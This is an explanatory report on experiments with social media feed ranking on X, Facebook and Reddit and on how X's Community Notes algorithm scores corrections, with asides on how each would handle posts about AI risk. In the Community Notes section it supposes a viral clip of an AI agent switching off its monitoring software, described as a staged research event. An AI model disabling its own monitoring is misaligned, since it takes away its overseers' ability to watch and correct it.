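| Sees the criminal investigations of Trump as unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
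| Holds an unfavourable view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows conservative accounts | +3.7 | +0.2 |

The issues in the first row include inflation, immigration and crime. All four changes from switching the algorithm on were statistically significant, and none of the changes from switching it off were. Neither switch had a detectable effect on affective polarization or on which party people identified with.

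These effects are small. On an index combining all the questions about policy and current events, turning on the algorithm moved people 0.12 SD in a conservative direction, enough to take someone from the 50th percentile to the 55th. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.04 to 0.21 SD, so the true effect could be very small. The change seems to have come mainly from Republicans and independents, although the sample was too small to test this reliably.

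The group that had the algorithm switched off was three times as large as the group that had it switched on, so a lack of data does not explain why switching it off did so little. For priorities, the margin of error was about 2 points either way. If switching off had undone the effect of switching on, the change in priorities would have been close to −4.7 points, which the data rule out.

Gauthier and colleagues think the difference comes from the accounts people follow. They used a browser extension to record the first 100 posts in some participants' feeds under each setting. News organisations supplied 27% of the posts in the chronological feed but 11% in the algorithmic one, while the share from political activists rose from 22% to 27%. Conservative posts gained more than liberal ones. People who switched the algorithm on then began following more conservative activists, whose posts they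 will still see if they later return to the chronological feed.

To check this, the researchers looked at the chronological feeds of people who had switched the algorithm on. These feeds contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had kept the chronological setting throughout. The opinions of people who switched the algorithm on also came to resemble those of long-term algorithm users. For instance, 41% of each group held an unfavourable view of Zelensky.

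The explanation is plausible but has a gap. Nobody in the experiment switched the algorithm on and then off again, so the researchers inferred that its effects persist by comparing different people. Participants who had chosen the chronological feed were older and better educated than the others, and used X more for news. The results held when the researchers adjusted for such differences, but the researchers could not adjust for traits they hadn't measured. People who change a default setting may simply react differently to what an algorithm shows them.

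### Why the Meta experiments found no effect on attitudes

Earlier and better-known experiments detected no effect of feed algorithms on political attitudes. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta changed what some Facebook and Instagram users saw, and they published the results in 2023. In one study, Guess and colleagues replaced the algorithmic feed with a chronological one. People used the platforms less and saw a different mix of political content, but Gauthier and colleagues note that users' polarization and political attitudes did not detectably change. A second study tested the effect of reshared posts, and a third, by Nyhan and colleagues, showed people fewer posts from like-minded sources on Facebook. Neither detected an effect on attitudes.

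The chronological-feed study is consistent with the results from X, because it only switched the algorithm off, and doing that on X had no detectable effect on attitudes either. By 2020 many Facebook users had spent years building a list of friends and pages with an algorithm's help, and they kept that list when their feed became chronological. Affective polarization also didn't change in either project. The opinions that did change on X were about policy priorities and current events, and such opinions are probably less fixed than feelings about a political party.

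Experiments in which people quit a platform fit this account. Quitting removes the followed accounts along with the algorithm, and a 2018 study found that deactivating Facebook reduced political polarization. The follow mechanism does less to explain the other two Meta studies, which changed the content of feeds and still found no effect. The results may differ simply because Facebook in 2020 was different from X in 2023.

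The computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi calls the X and Meta results complementary in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026). He argues that X's algorithm promotes whatever engages people, which happened to be conservative politics in that country and year. Gauthier and colleagues add that the preferences of a platform's owner may matter. Under either view, the same kind of algorithm could push opinion in another direction elsewhere.

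Like other trials that change only some users' feeds, these experiments can also miss ranking's effect on what people write. If engagement ranking leads writers to produce angrier posts, those posts also reach users with chronological feeds.

### From political priorities to AI

None of these feed experiments asked about AI risk. Among the X results, the one on priorities is the most relevant, since people who worry about AI also have to decide how much it matters compared with inflation or crime. In a similar example, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute on algorithms and collective intelligence says that if climate change poses a much greater immediate risk than artificial general intelligence, it should get more money and attention, so the public needs to judge the relative size of the two risks accurately. The essay also says there is no decisive evidence on whether engagement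 ranking helps or hinders people in forming accurate beliefs.

The X experiment gives some reason for concern. The two randomly assigned groups faced the same inflation, crime and war, but after seven weeks a setting in the app had led them to rank the issues differently. The experiment doesn't show which group was closer to the truth. Similarly, a feed that led users to give AI higher priority could be correcting neglect or spreading panic.

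It is also hard to guess which way an engagement-ranked feed would push people on AI. The subject is not yet tied to either party, and both a frightening clip and a post mocking people who are frightened can draw replies. The follow mechanism would apply more readily to AI. Someone who sees one viral video about extinction and follows its maker will keep getting the maker's view of AI, even under a chronological feed. If the algorithm also shows fewer posts from news organisations, as it did on X, the viewer will see less independent reporting to compare that view with.

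Researchers could test this by repeating the X experiment and asking participants about AI before and after. Participants would need to answer factual questions and estimate probabilities as well as rank priorities, and they would need to be people who do not already use the algorithmic feed. A simple comparison would need about 1,090 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.12 SD. Gauthier and colleagues had about 600 in each of the groups that started on the chronological feed.

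## Feeds re-ranked for constructive posts and reliable news

Besides chronological order, alternatives to engagement ranking include feeds that favour constructive posts or make room for news from reliable outlets. The largest test of such feeds is the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, which began as a contest to design better ranking algorithms and ended with an experiment on Facebook, Reddit and X around the 2024 US presidential election. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) report the results in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*. They use "prosocial" to describe content that informs people or eases hostility between groups.

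### How a browser extension re-orders a feed

When a participant opened X, a browser extension intercepted the first 50 posts before they appeared on screen and sent their text to the researchers' server. A program there, the ranker, could move, delete or add posts, and the server returned the new feed to the browser. Reddit worked the same way. Facebook supplies posts in small batches, so the extension fetched 10 and then another 35. Ads stayed where they were, as did pictures and videos without text.

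The researchers' server took half a second to return every feed, including the control group's unchanged feeds. People may use a site less if it loads slowly, and the equal delay was meant to keep that from being mistaken for an effect of the ranking.

Two of the five rankers relied on Perspective API, a service from Google's Jigsaw unit that uses language models to score a text from 0 to 1 for particular traits. Jigsaw trained the models on 11,973 online comments that people had rated. When one comment contains reasoning and another does not, the model that scores reasoning gives the first a higher score about 87% of the time.

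The ranker called Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic combined the scores like this:

Score = B − ½P − ½T

B is the average score for six constructive traits: reasoning, personal stories, affinity, compassion, respect and curiosity. P is the average of three scores: one for fearmongering, one for stereotyping, and one that combines scapegoating, moral outrage and alienation. T is the average score for toxicity, insults, threats and attacks on someone's identity.

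In the earlier example, one post about an AI safety test was careful and the other accused the researchers of hiding a disaster. If the careful post gets 0.30 for B, 0.05 for P and 0 for T, its score is 0.30 − 0.025 = 0.275. If the angry post gets 0.10, 0.50 and 0.20, its score is 0.10 − 0.25 − 0.10 = −0.25. The careful post now goes first, reversing the order under engagement ranking. But it would go first even if its calm explanation of the test were wrong.

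The models can also measure the wrong feature of a text. Stray and colleagues dropped a model meant to detect nuance because it mostly measured comment length.

### The five rankers

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge received 21 entries, and three of them reached the final experiment. The organisers added the two Perspective rankers, which were partly funded by Jigsaw. The simpler one, Uprank Bridging, rewarded constructive posts without penalising hostile ones. Both Perspective rankers reordered posts without adding or removing any, moving them by about 15 places in a batch of 50.

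Diverse Approval replaced posts about political and social issues with others that both Republicans and Democrats were expected to like. GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, rated from 1 to 5 how "valuable, interesting, and engaging" an average Republican and an average Democrat would find each candidate post. A post needed at least a 3 for both. Diverse Approval comes closest of the five rankers to bridging. Jigsaw calls its six constructive traits "bridging attributes", but they describe how a post is written, and a polite, well-argued post can still appeal to only one side. However, Diverse Approval relies on predicted reactions, which the researchers did not systematically check against ratings from real Republicans and Democrats. Community Notes uses ratings from actual users.

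Challenging Stereotypes replaced the most political fifth of the feed with posts that contradict what people expect of each party, such as a well-known liberal expressing scepticism about immigration. It also searched for posts in which a source the user generally agreed with took a position the user did not share, or a source the user generally disagreed with took a position the user did share.

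Add News inserted posts from 95 outlets that two rating services, NewsGuard and Ad Fontes, consider reliable. Half of the pool came from moderate outlets, a quarter from left-leaning ones and a quarter from right-leaning ones. The ranker chose posts on topics similar to those already in the user's feed and limited the added posts to 15% of what the user saw in a day.

### What changed over six months

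The researchers screened more than 250,000 people to find 9,386 who used at least one of the platforms on a desktop computer, completed a survey and kept the extension for at least a week. They randomly assigned each person to one of the rankers or to the control group. The experiment ran from September 2024 to February 2025, with surveys at sign-up, in the week before the November election and in the week before the January inauguration. Three of the rankers started about a month late, so by the last survey people had used a changed feed for roughly three to four months. Only 3,739 people answered that survey, although dropout was similar in every group.

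In the table, an asterisk marks results that are statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Ranker | Affective polarization (SD) | News knowledge (SD) | User experience (SD) | Time on X (minutes a day) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042* | −0.028 | −0.016 | +0.48* |
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | +0.041 | −0.025 | +0.15 |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.019 | −0.010 | −0.51* |
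| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.019 | −0.064* | +0.36* |
| Add News | −0.044* | −0.089 | −0.068* | +0.19 |
| **All five together** | **−0.027*** | **−0.024** | **−0.038*** | **+0.32*** |

The polarization index combines the feeling thermometer with questions about how comfortable people are having friends from each party. On the thermometer alone, the gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other party shrank by 1.5 points, from an average of about 40. That change narrowly misses statistical significance at the 5% level, although the change in the full index is significant. People seem to have become slightly warmer towards the other party and slightly cooler towards their own. Stray and colleagues point out that the gap has grown by about 0.6 points a year in recent decades, so the change equals about two and a half years of growth. This comparison makes the change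 sound larger than it is, since a 40-point gap would still be 38.5 points.

The polarization result could also be a fluke. The study's preregistration (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, 2024, *Prosocial Ranking Challenge*) lists ten primary outcomes, and the more outcomes researchers test, the more likely it is that one will pass the significance threshold by chance. The result would not be statistically significant after a strict correction for this. But the estimates for all five rankers are in the same direction, and two earlier experiments found effects of a similar size.

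The statistical evidence for the decline in user experience is stronger. Participants said whether, in the previous two weeks, they had made a meaningful connection on each platform, learned something useful, or seen something that affected them badly or that they considered bad for the world. Two rankers, Add News and Challenging Stereotypes, account for most of the decline. Stray and colleagues suggest this is because news is often unpleasant and because these rankers added posts from accounts people had not chosen to follow. The second reason can't be the whole explanation, because Diverse Approval also added such posts without a similar decline.

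General trust in other people rose by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale. Well-being, empathy for the other party and support for political violence did not detectably change.

Stray and colleagues report that, for all the rankers combined, people spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook and 0.20 fewer on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X. These small differences amount to changes of roughly 7%, 11% and 11% because participants spent only a few minutes a day on each site in a desktop browser. Nobody has explained why use of X increased.

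The overall figures for time need caution because they are almost identical to those for the two Perspective rankers alone. The overall estimate for X is 0.32 minutes, but a simple average of the five rankers' effects would be 0.13. This is probably because the statistical model compares people only with controls who have the same start date, and most of the controls' dates match those of the Perspective rankers. Four of the five rankers still had positive estimates for X, so ranking differently would not necessarily reduce the time users spend on a platform. But Diverse Approval, the ranker closest to real bridging, reduced time on X by half a minute per person per day.

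### More news without more knowledge

To measure news knowledge, the researchers showed people five recent political headlines in each survey, two or three of which they had altered to make them false. In one false headline, a federal court ruled that Google was not an illegal monopoly. People marked each headline as true or false, or said they were unsure.

None of the rankers improved participants' scores on the news knowledge test, including Add News, which was meant to increase knowledge. The 95% confidence interval for its effect runs from about −0.22 to +0.04 SD, so even a very small gain is unlikely. One possible explanation is that the test used top headlines, which people in the control group could easily have seen elsewhere during an election. Another is that Add News matched stories to what people already read about, so a football fan may have received more football news.

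The added posts may also have been easy to scroll past. In *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*, Li, Wertz and colleagues (2026) simulated 13,835 users with a language model and gave them feeds of 40 real posts. Three of the team also helped design Add News. News accounted for 1.1% of the simulated users' likes, comments, reposts and follows in unaltered feeds. The share was 7.6% when two news posts replaced others at random positions, and 40.8% when those two posts were near the top.

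That is a good reason to test placement on people, but it is not much evidence of how they would respond. Each simulated user took in the whole feed at once, while a person scrolls and stops. Li and colleagues measured engagement, but someone can like a headline without remembering it.

Across all the rankers, knowledge fell by 0.15 SD among participants who were not Democrats but barely changed among Democrats. This difference comes from one of many subgroup comparisons, so it could be due to chance, but anyone who wants to use such a ranker should check for it.

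### Two earlier experiments

A shorter experiment on X tested the effect of hostile political posts more directly. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) studied 1,256 people for ten days in the summer of 2024. A language model checked each political post for eight features, such as hostility towards the other party, support for political violence or opposition to bipartisan cooperation. Posts with at least four of these features counted as polarizing and made up about 11% of what participants saw.

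After three days of ordinary feeds, Piccardi and colleagues pushed polarizing posts down for some people, reducing how many they saw by 91%, and added more for others. A week later, people who saw fewer of these posts felt 2.1 points warmer towards the other party than their control group did, and people who saw more felt 2.5 points cooler than theirs. The opposite results make it more likely that the posts were the cause. Participants also felt less angry and sad while reading the reduced feed, but this difference was gone in the survey after the experiment. Sharing, liking and time on X did not change significantly.

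Stray and colleagues compare their 1.5 points with this 2.1, but their figure measures the gap between feelings about the two parties, while the 2.1 points measure warmth towards the other party.

In the older experiment, *Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization*, Levy (2021) randomly assigned American Facebook users in 2018 to be offered subscriptions to liberal outlets, conservative outlets or neither. About half of those with an offer subscribed to at least one outlet. Two months later, the gap on the thermometer was 0.58 points smaller among people offered outlets from the opposing side than among people offered outlets from their own, or 0.96 points smaller for those who subscribed. Levy detected no effect on political opinions. Facebook's algorithm also showed people fewer posts from the opposing outlets they had subscribed to than from outlets on their own side.

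Stray and colleagues cite a review that found one-off interventions, such as a conversation or a quiz, reduce hostility by about 5.4 points on average. They argue for changing the feed because those effects fade, whereas a platform can leave a new algorithm running.

### Whether effects would grow on a whole platform

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's organisers expect that the effects would be larger if a platform adopted one of these rankers. *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* gives three reasons: the experiment did not reach people's phones, people who are less polarized share less polarizing material, and writers would adapt to what the new algorithm rewards.

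If a participant did half of their scrolling on a phone, re-ranking the phone feed too might double the effect. The fall in polarization would then be about 0.05 SD, which is still very small.

Stray and colleagues cite research in which less polarized users liked and shared posts that were less polarizing. Their own data could help test this, since the extension recorded 1.2 million posts and comments by participants. But when the organisers announced the results, they had not yet analysed the text, so they did not know whether people with calmer feeds wrote more calmly.

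Writers respond to algorithms, and Stray and colleagues cite both theory and observations of this. It is much less clear that writers would respond by writing better posts. They might learn which features the model scores highly and add those. *CHASE* (2026), a framework for simulating this problem, has a language model rank a set of documents, identify what the successful ones have in common and rewrite others to match, while the ranking system stays the same. On a platform with the Perspective formula, a writer could raise a misleading post's score by adding a personal story and polite phrases. Under the discarded nuance model, making the post longer might have been enough. Writers could also express anger in pictures or videos without text, which the rankers in the experiment left in place.

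One simulation of a whole platform modestly supports the organisers' view. In *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) used a language model to simulate 500 users who could post, repost and follow one another. When the platform favoured posts with Jigsaw's constructive traits, the share of follows that crossed political lines rose from about 8% to 13%. Strongly partisan users also lost some of their advantage in attracting attention, but attention became slightly more concentrated on a few posts. The changes were small even though Larooij and Törnberg had deliberately made the intervention stronger than a commercial platform would.

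The simulated users did not try to become popular, so the simulation leaves out the adaptation that the organisers are relying on. A proper test would need a platform's help to change the feed for everyone in some communities, leave it unchanged in others, and track what people write over the following months.

### Who could install such a ranker

Platforms could reach the most people with a re-ranked feed, because they control the default feed and the phone app. The results on time spent make the commercial case for re-ranking stronger on X than on Facebook or Reddit. But any platform would have to accept that some users may like the new feed less.

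A user could instead install a ranker as a browser extension, as the participants did, but its maker has to keep it working, and it may depend on outside services. According to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Jigsaw will close the service on December 31, 2026, after which nobody will be able to run the two Perspective rankers as tested. Another language model could score the posts, but researchers would have to check whether it produced the same order and effects.

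Some social networks let outside developers supply feeds, so re-ranking posts there does not require an extension. Members of the Challenge team are building GreenEarth, a set of open-source tools for making and choosing feeds on Bluesky and other apps that use the same technical standard. Such feeds affect only the people who choose them, who may already be the least interested in angry posts. Participants in the Challenge did not choose their ranker, so its results do not show what happens when people do.

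A law could require platforms to let users choose between feeds. The EU's Digital Services Act already requires the largest platforms to offer at least one version of their recommendations that does not use profiling. A chronological feed can satisfy that rule, but switching to one had no detectable effect on opinions in the experiment on X. A law meant to produce feeds like those in the Challenge would have to make platforms accept rankers from other developers. Those developers would see much of what appears in a user's feed, so the law would also need privacy rules.

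### Who decides what counts as constructive

Any of these routes gives someone the power to define a good post, which critics can reasonably call a political decision. Chenyan Jia, one of Piccardi's co-authors, told Northeastern University that "we didn't remove anything", because the team was wary of concerns about censorship. Moving posts down is meaningfully different from deleting them, since a determined reader could still scroll to them. But when the new order cuts how many of those posts people see by 91%, most people will notice little difference. Three of the Challenge's rankers went further by adding or replacing posts.

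Engagement ranking isn't neutral either, because a company chooses its weights. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant difference between their ranker's effects on Democrats and Republicans, which is some reassurance that it did not serve one party. The criteria still aren't neutral, since someone may oppose a bipartisan deal because it is bad. Jigsaw's definition of moral outrage covers anger at people who seem to violate the writer's ethical values, which would include a victim's anger at someone who had harmed them.

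Stray and colleagues say they want to make conflict constructive rather than remove it. They published their criteria, which at least lets people argue about them. Letting users choose among several rankers would reduce the power of any one designer, although whoever picks the default would keep much of it.

### What the rankers would do to posts about AI risk

None of these experiments asked people about AI, but the published criteria show how some posts about it would score. Jigsaw defines fearmongering as deliberately arousing fear or alarm about an issue. A researcher who posts an explanation of why AI might cause human extinction is trying to alarm people, and may have good reason to. The Perspective formula gives reasoning and fearmongering equal and opposite weights, so if the post scored 0.8 on both, the two scores would cancel out.

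Challenging Stereotypes filters such posts more strictly. It rejects those that its model rates as too pessimistic or too specialised, and its instructions classify a post as conspiratorial if it "promotes/reflects a lack of social trust". A well-documented argument that AI companies can't be trusted to test their own systems could fail all three checks. The same filters would also remove a lot of baseless panic, but they assess both kinds of post by tone, when the important difference between them is the evidence.

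The benefits measured so far would also matter less for AI, since neither party is closely identified with the subject yet. It matters more that people know what happened in an incident or what researchers disagree about, and a calmer feed doesn't guarantee that. Of the five rankers, Add News had the largest estimated reduction in polarization but also the lowest estimate for knowledge.

A ranker for posts about AI could use different criteria, such as whether a post includes a link to the original test or incident report, or a statement of whether the event was staged. A frightening post that met those criteria could then rank high in the feed.

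## How Community Notes decides which corrections to show

Community Notes, X's system in which users write and rate short corrections, can add a missing fact directly below a misleading post, whereas re-ranking a feed only changes the post's position. The system shows a correction, called a note, only when raters with differing views find it helpful. It began in January 2021 as a Twitter pilot called Birdwatch. By June 2026, about 1.4 million people had written or rated at least one note, according to an updated version of *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford, 2025).

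### From a proposal to a published note

Suppose the clip of an AI agent switching off its monitoring software spreads on X without mention that researchers staged the event. A contributor could propose a note explaining that it was staged. According to X's developer documentation, a note can be at most 280 characters long and must link to a source, and X asks the writer to classify the post as misleading or not.

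New contributors have to rate other people's notes before they can write any. Under the rules Twitter announced in 2022, they needed a verified phone number, at least six months on the site and no recent rule violations. They started with a "Rating Impact" score of zero and could write notes once it reached five. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025) explains that this score rises when a contributor's rating matches the status a note eventually gets, and falls when it doesn't. Other users can request a note, and if enough do, X alerts some of its best note writers. AI accounts have also written notes since late 2025, but R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* says that people still rate those notes.

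Before the public sees a proposed note, raters mark it "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful" and can tick reasons for their choice. Once a note has at least five ratings, the algorithm labels it helpful, not helpful or in need of more ratings. X shows notes labelled helpful to everyone who sees the post.

A note's status can change as more ratings come in, so a note may appear and later disappear. According to Community Notes documentation (2024), the status locks after two weeks. X says its staff cannot edit notes, although the person who wrote the post can request an additional review.

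### The rating model

At first, Birdwatch used a supermajority vote, in which a note needed "helpful" ratings from at least 84% of its raters. A large enough group with similar opinions could therefore publish whatever it liked. On February 28, 2022, Twitter replaced the vote with a model described by Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*. It counts a helpful rating as 1 and an unhelpful one as 0, and predicts each rating like this:

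Predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

- μ is the overall mean, which reflects how readily raters in general call notes helpful.
- iᵤ is the rater intercept. It is high for a lenient rater who approves of most notes and low for a strict one.
- iₙ is the note intercept, or how helpful people find the note beyond what the other terms explain. This number decides whether X shows it.
- fᵤ and fₙ are the rater factor and the note factor, which place the rater and the note on a single line of disagreement. If both are positive or both negative, their product raises the predicted rating. If they have opposite signs, it lowers it.

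The model has no data on which party a rater supports. It starts with arbitrary factors and adjusts all the numbers until its predictions are close to the real ratings. As a result, people who rate the same notes alike get similar factors. In an example from Meta's *Community Notes*, Alex and Harshita rate five notes on football videos as helpful, and Maria rates all five as unhelpful. If all three later rate a new note as helpful, Maria's rating is more informative because she usually disagrees with the other two.

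A simplified example has eight raters, four with a factor of +1 and four with a factor of −1. The overall mean is 0.5, and every rater's intercept is zero. Community Notes originally required a note to have an intercept of at least 0.40 to be shown.

| Note | Helpful ratings, +1 side | Helpful ratings, −1 side | Note factor | Note intercept | Shown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0.5 | 0 | No |
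| B | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 0 | 0.25 | No |
| C | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 0 | 0.5 | Yes |

For Note A, the model predicts 0.5 + 0 + (1 × 0.5) = 1 for one side and 0.5 + 0 + (−1 × 0.5) = 0 for the other. These predictions match the ratings exactly, so viewpoint explains all the ratings and the note gets no credit for being helpful. Note B has no slant, but its 75% approval rate is only 0.25 above the mean. In this example, a note passes only if the percentages of raters on each side who found it helpful average at least 90%.

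Adding more raters from one side wouldn't get Note A shown. If all 21 raters on the +1 side approved and all 4 on the −1 side did not, the note would have 84% approval and pass the old vote, but its intercept would still be zero.

Twitter's own survey suggests that this works as intended for American politics. People found the notes chosen by the model more helpful than those chosen by simpler methods, by about 3 percentage points among Democrats and 10 among Republicans.

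### Why the intercept carries a heavier penalty

The example leaves out the real model's penalty on large intercepts and factors. The real model minimises the total squared error of its predictions plus 0.15 times the square of each intercept and 0.03 times the square of each factor. A large intercept therefore adds five times as much to the penalty as an equally large factor.

This matters most when all the ratings come from one side. Suppose eight raters with a factor of +1 all approve of a note. Their ratings are 0.5 above the mean, either because the note is good or because it merely appeals to that side. An intercept of 0.5 with a factor of zero would fit perfectly, and so would an intercept of zero with a factor of 0.5. Under the unequal penalties, the solution with the smallest total penalty is a factor of about 0.42 and an intercept of about 0.08, which is far too low an intercept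 for the note to pass. With equal penalties, both would be about 0.25.

Note C keeps nearly all of its 0.5 under the same penalties. A factor can't explain approval from both sides, because it would raise the prediction for one side and lower it for the other. Wojcik and colleagues chose the heavier penalty because they considered showing a bad note worse than missing a good one.

The model then runs again with fewer raters. The 2022 version dropped people whose early ratings matched the provisional verdicts less than 66% of the time, along with people who had written too many unhelpful notes. These filters removed about half of the raters.

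### What has changed since 2022

The threshold of 0.40 still applies. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues recalculated the scores of notes written since January 2024, using the models that make roughly nine in ten decisions to publish a note. No note that scored below 0.40 had a final status of "helpful".

X has added other conditions around that number. *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026) reports that the note factor must lie between −0.5 and 0.5 and that a note needs a minimum surplus of helpful ratings. According to Community Notes documentation (2025), a note also faces a higher threshold if an unexpected number of raters mark it "incorrect". A rule added that February labels a note unhelpful if raters on both sides mostly reject it.

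X now also runs the model several times on different sets of ratings. The core version covers countries where the system is well established, an expansion version covers newer ones, and topic versions use only notes on a particular subject. According to a public comment to the Oversight Board (2025), which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, X announced in November 2025 a pilot of another way to combine ratings, after criticism that notes appeared too slowly.

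### Enough ratings, and honest ones

This method requires many ratings from people whose views the model has already estimated. The original system ignored ratings from anyone who had made fewer than ten. Of the notes written since January 2024, 9.4% were rated helpful and 87.1% were labelled as needing more ratings. That label is a little misleading, since Notes A and B would both get it, and neither would be published however many more ratings it received in the same proportions.

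Notes on technical subjects may be especially short of raters. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues cite a finding that raters are less likely to rate notes on claims that take more effort to research. Checking a note about an AI safety test might mean reading a long technical report, whereas raters can often check a fake photograph in a minute.

The model also treats ratings as sincere opinions, but contributors have reasons to rate strategically. Rating Impact rewards agreement with the final verdict, so someone who wants permission to write notes does best by rating the way they expect the verdict to go. To limit copying, the 2022 filter evaluated raters only on ratings they gave before a note had a label.

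Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026), in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, suggest that the reward may also make people more negative. They compared ratings from the eight months before the switch to the bridging model with those from the seven months after. Contributors divided less neatly into two opposing groups after the switch, but the negative share of their interactions rose from 32% to 39%, possibly because a rater can reject a note after finding one flaw but has to check its sources to approve it properly. Other parts of the system also changed during those months, so the new model may not have caused either shift, although both shifts also appeared among people who contributed in both periods.

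Organised groups can do more damage. In a case reported in the Columbia Journalism Review, a conspiracy account called Shadow of Ezra posted a claim about Jacqueline Kennedy and methamphetamine. A note refuting it reached helpful status in about three hours. The account then asked its more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to rate the note unhelpful, and after about a day the note lost its status. The timing doesn't prove that the appeal caused the change, but the Tow Center, which investigated the case, found at least twenty other such appeals by that account and another channel.

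In simulations, *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) found that coordinated raters could completely suppress the helpful notes they targeted without affecting most other notes. The bridging model makes it hard for one side to publish a note alone, but it also gives each side a near-veto.

### Disagreements that one line cannot show

Wojcik and colleagues used a single factor because their dataset was small and a second one barely improved the predictions. They expected to add more as the system grew. Andreou and Sirivianos report that X still uses a single factor in each of its models, although the data now support at least two.

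Andreou and Sirivianos refitted the basic model to 212.9 million ratings and tested different numbers of factors on ratings they had held back. Adding a second factor cut the prediction error by 6%, while adding a third cut it by only 0.3%. The main factor looks like left against right. They interpret the second as trust in institutions because notes on Covid and Ukraine have the most extreme scores on it, but they didn't measure anyone's trust directly. A second factor learned from other topics also helped predict how people would rate notes on Covid and Ukraine, so it captures more than whether a note is about those topics, though it may not be the same factor they call trust.

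Among heavily rated notes that barely divided people politically, X had published 71.5% of those that also caused little disagreement on the second line, but only 11.7% of those that caused the most. Adding a second factor to the model would not by itself lead X to publish the rest of the latter group, because their intercepts are low with or without it, and some may be worse notes. But it would reveal their strong support at one end of the second line, which appears in the current model only as weaker overall appeal.

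This is likely to matter for AI, because views on AI risk do not follow party lines closely. Suppose a post warns that AI could cause human extinction, and a note wrongly says that researchers have disproved this. Ten left-wing and ten right-wing raters see the note. In each group, nine think such warnings are hype and approve of the note, while one takes them seriously and rejects it. Approval is 90% in both groups, so under the assumptions of the earlier example the intercept is exactly 0.40. The note passes even though both raters who take the warnings seriously rejected it.

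When the model has no factor for a disagreement, bridging works like a supermajority vote. A second factor for views on AI would explain all twenty ratings and reduce the note's intercept to zero. The error could also favour notes that express alarm about AI, since majorities in both parties think AI is developing too quickly. If the raters were evenly split on AI, the note would not be shown with or without the second factor.

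Trust in institutions could also divide raters of AI notes. Much of the evidence on AI incidents comes from the companies that built the systems, and someone who distrusts those companies may reject an accurate note that cites them. A designer could require agreement across both divides, which would publish fewer notes, or across either one, which would publish more. X could also fit a topic-specific version of its model to AI notes alone, so that the model's single factor captured the main disagreement about AI, provided enough people rated such notes.

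No one has tested whether notes about AI risk divide raters in this way. X published 21.7% of the notes that Andreou and Sirivianos classified as about AI and technology, twice the overall rate of 10.85%. These notes were also among the least politically divisive. But the keywords for that category include "AI" and "deepfake", so it probably contains many notes that only identify a picture as fake.

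If AI becomes a partisan issue, the model will detect the disagreement but publish fewer of the notes that provoke it. *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2026) examined 1.9 million notes and compared the line on which the model places raters with political data from 13 countries. The line captured the main political divide in each country, and notes about four recent elections were less likely than others to be published.

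### The versions on other platforms

Meta has the most extensive copy of Community Notes, on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. The system replaced Meta's outside fact-checkers in the United States, the only country where it had fully launched by September 2026. Meta was then beginning tests in 16 Latin American countries, where it will keep fact-checkers until it is satisfied with the results.

Meta also requires agreement between people who have rated differently in the past, and locks a published note's status after two weeks. Its notes can be longer, up to 500 characters, but raters choose only between "helpful" and "not helpful". If raters agree that a note fits identical or nearly identical posts, Meta adds it to those. Meta also notifies some people who shared or commented on a post before it received a note, which could help correct a misleading AI clip after most viewers have moved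 on.

The platforms' versions of Community Notes differ most in what outsiders can check. X publishes its code and ratings, which allowed Andreou and Sirivianos to look for a second line of disagreement. Meta says it is still working out how best to share information about its system. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues say TikTok and YouTube have launched similar features.

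## What Community Notes have achieved, and whether they could cover claims about AI

Once a note appears under a misleading post on X, people share the post much less. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues, 2025) estimated that noted posts gained 46% fewer reposts and 44% fewer likes over the next 48 hours than they would have without the note. *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on X (formerly Twitter)* (Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues, 2026) estimated a 61% fall in reposts. Both studies cover misleading posts on all subjects, not specifically AI.

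### How much less people share a noted post

X doesn't assign notes at random, so each team had to estimate how the posts would have spread without them. In the spring of 2023, Slaughter and colleagues recorded the reposts, likes, replies and views of 40,078 posts every five minutes. Contributors had proposed notes on all of these posts, but X showed a note on only 6,757. For each of those, the researchers built a "synthetic control", a weighted average of posts whose proposed notes never appeared. They chose the weights so that the average closely matched the noted post's growth in the hours before its note appeared. The estimated effect is the difference between the two after that point. As a check, the researchers repeated the analysis as if each note had appeared an hour early, and found no difference during that hour.

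Chuai and colleagues studied a larger set of 237,180 English-language posts from October 2022 to June 2024. They paired each noted post with one that had no visible note but was similar in topic, tone and author's follower count. They compared how reposting changed in the two groups when the notes appeared, a method called difference-in-differences. The notes cut reposts by 36% in the first hour and by 67% in the twelfth.

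The two estimates are closer than they look. Slaughter and colleagues point out that an earlier version of the other team's analysis gives falls of 46% to 55% for the months both studies cover. The effect then grew as the programme matured.

Both methods can overstate a note's effect. If a news report exposes a false post, raters may approve the note and users may stop sharing the post at about the same time. The estimated effect of the note would then include any drop in sharing caused by the news report. Slaughter and colleagues partly addressed this by repeating their analysis using only comparison posts whose notes had scored highly, and their conclusions held.

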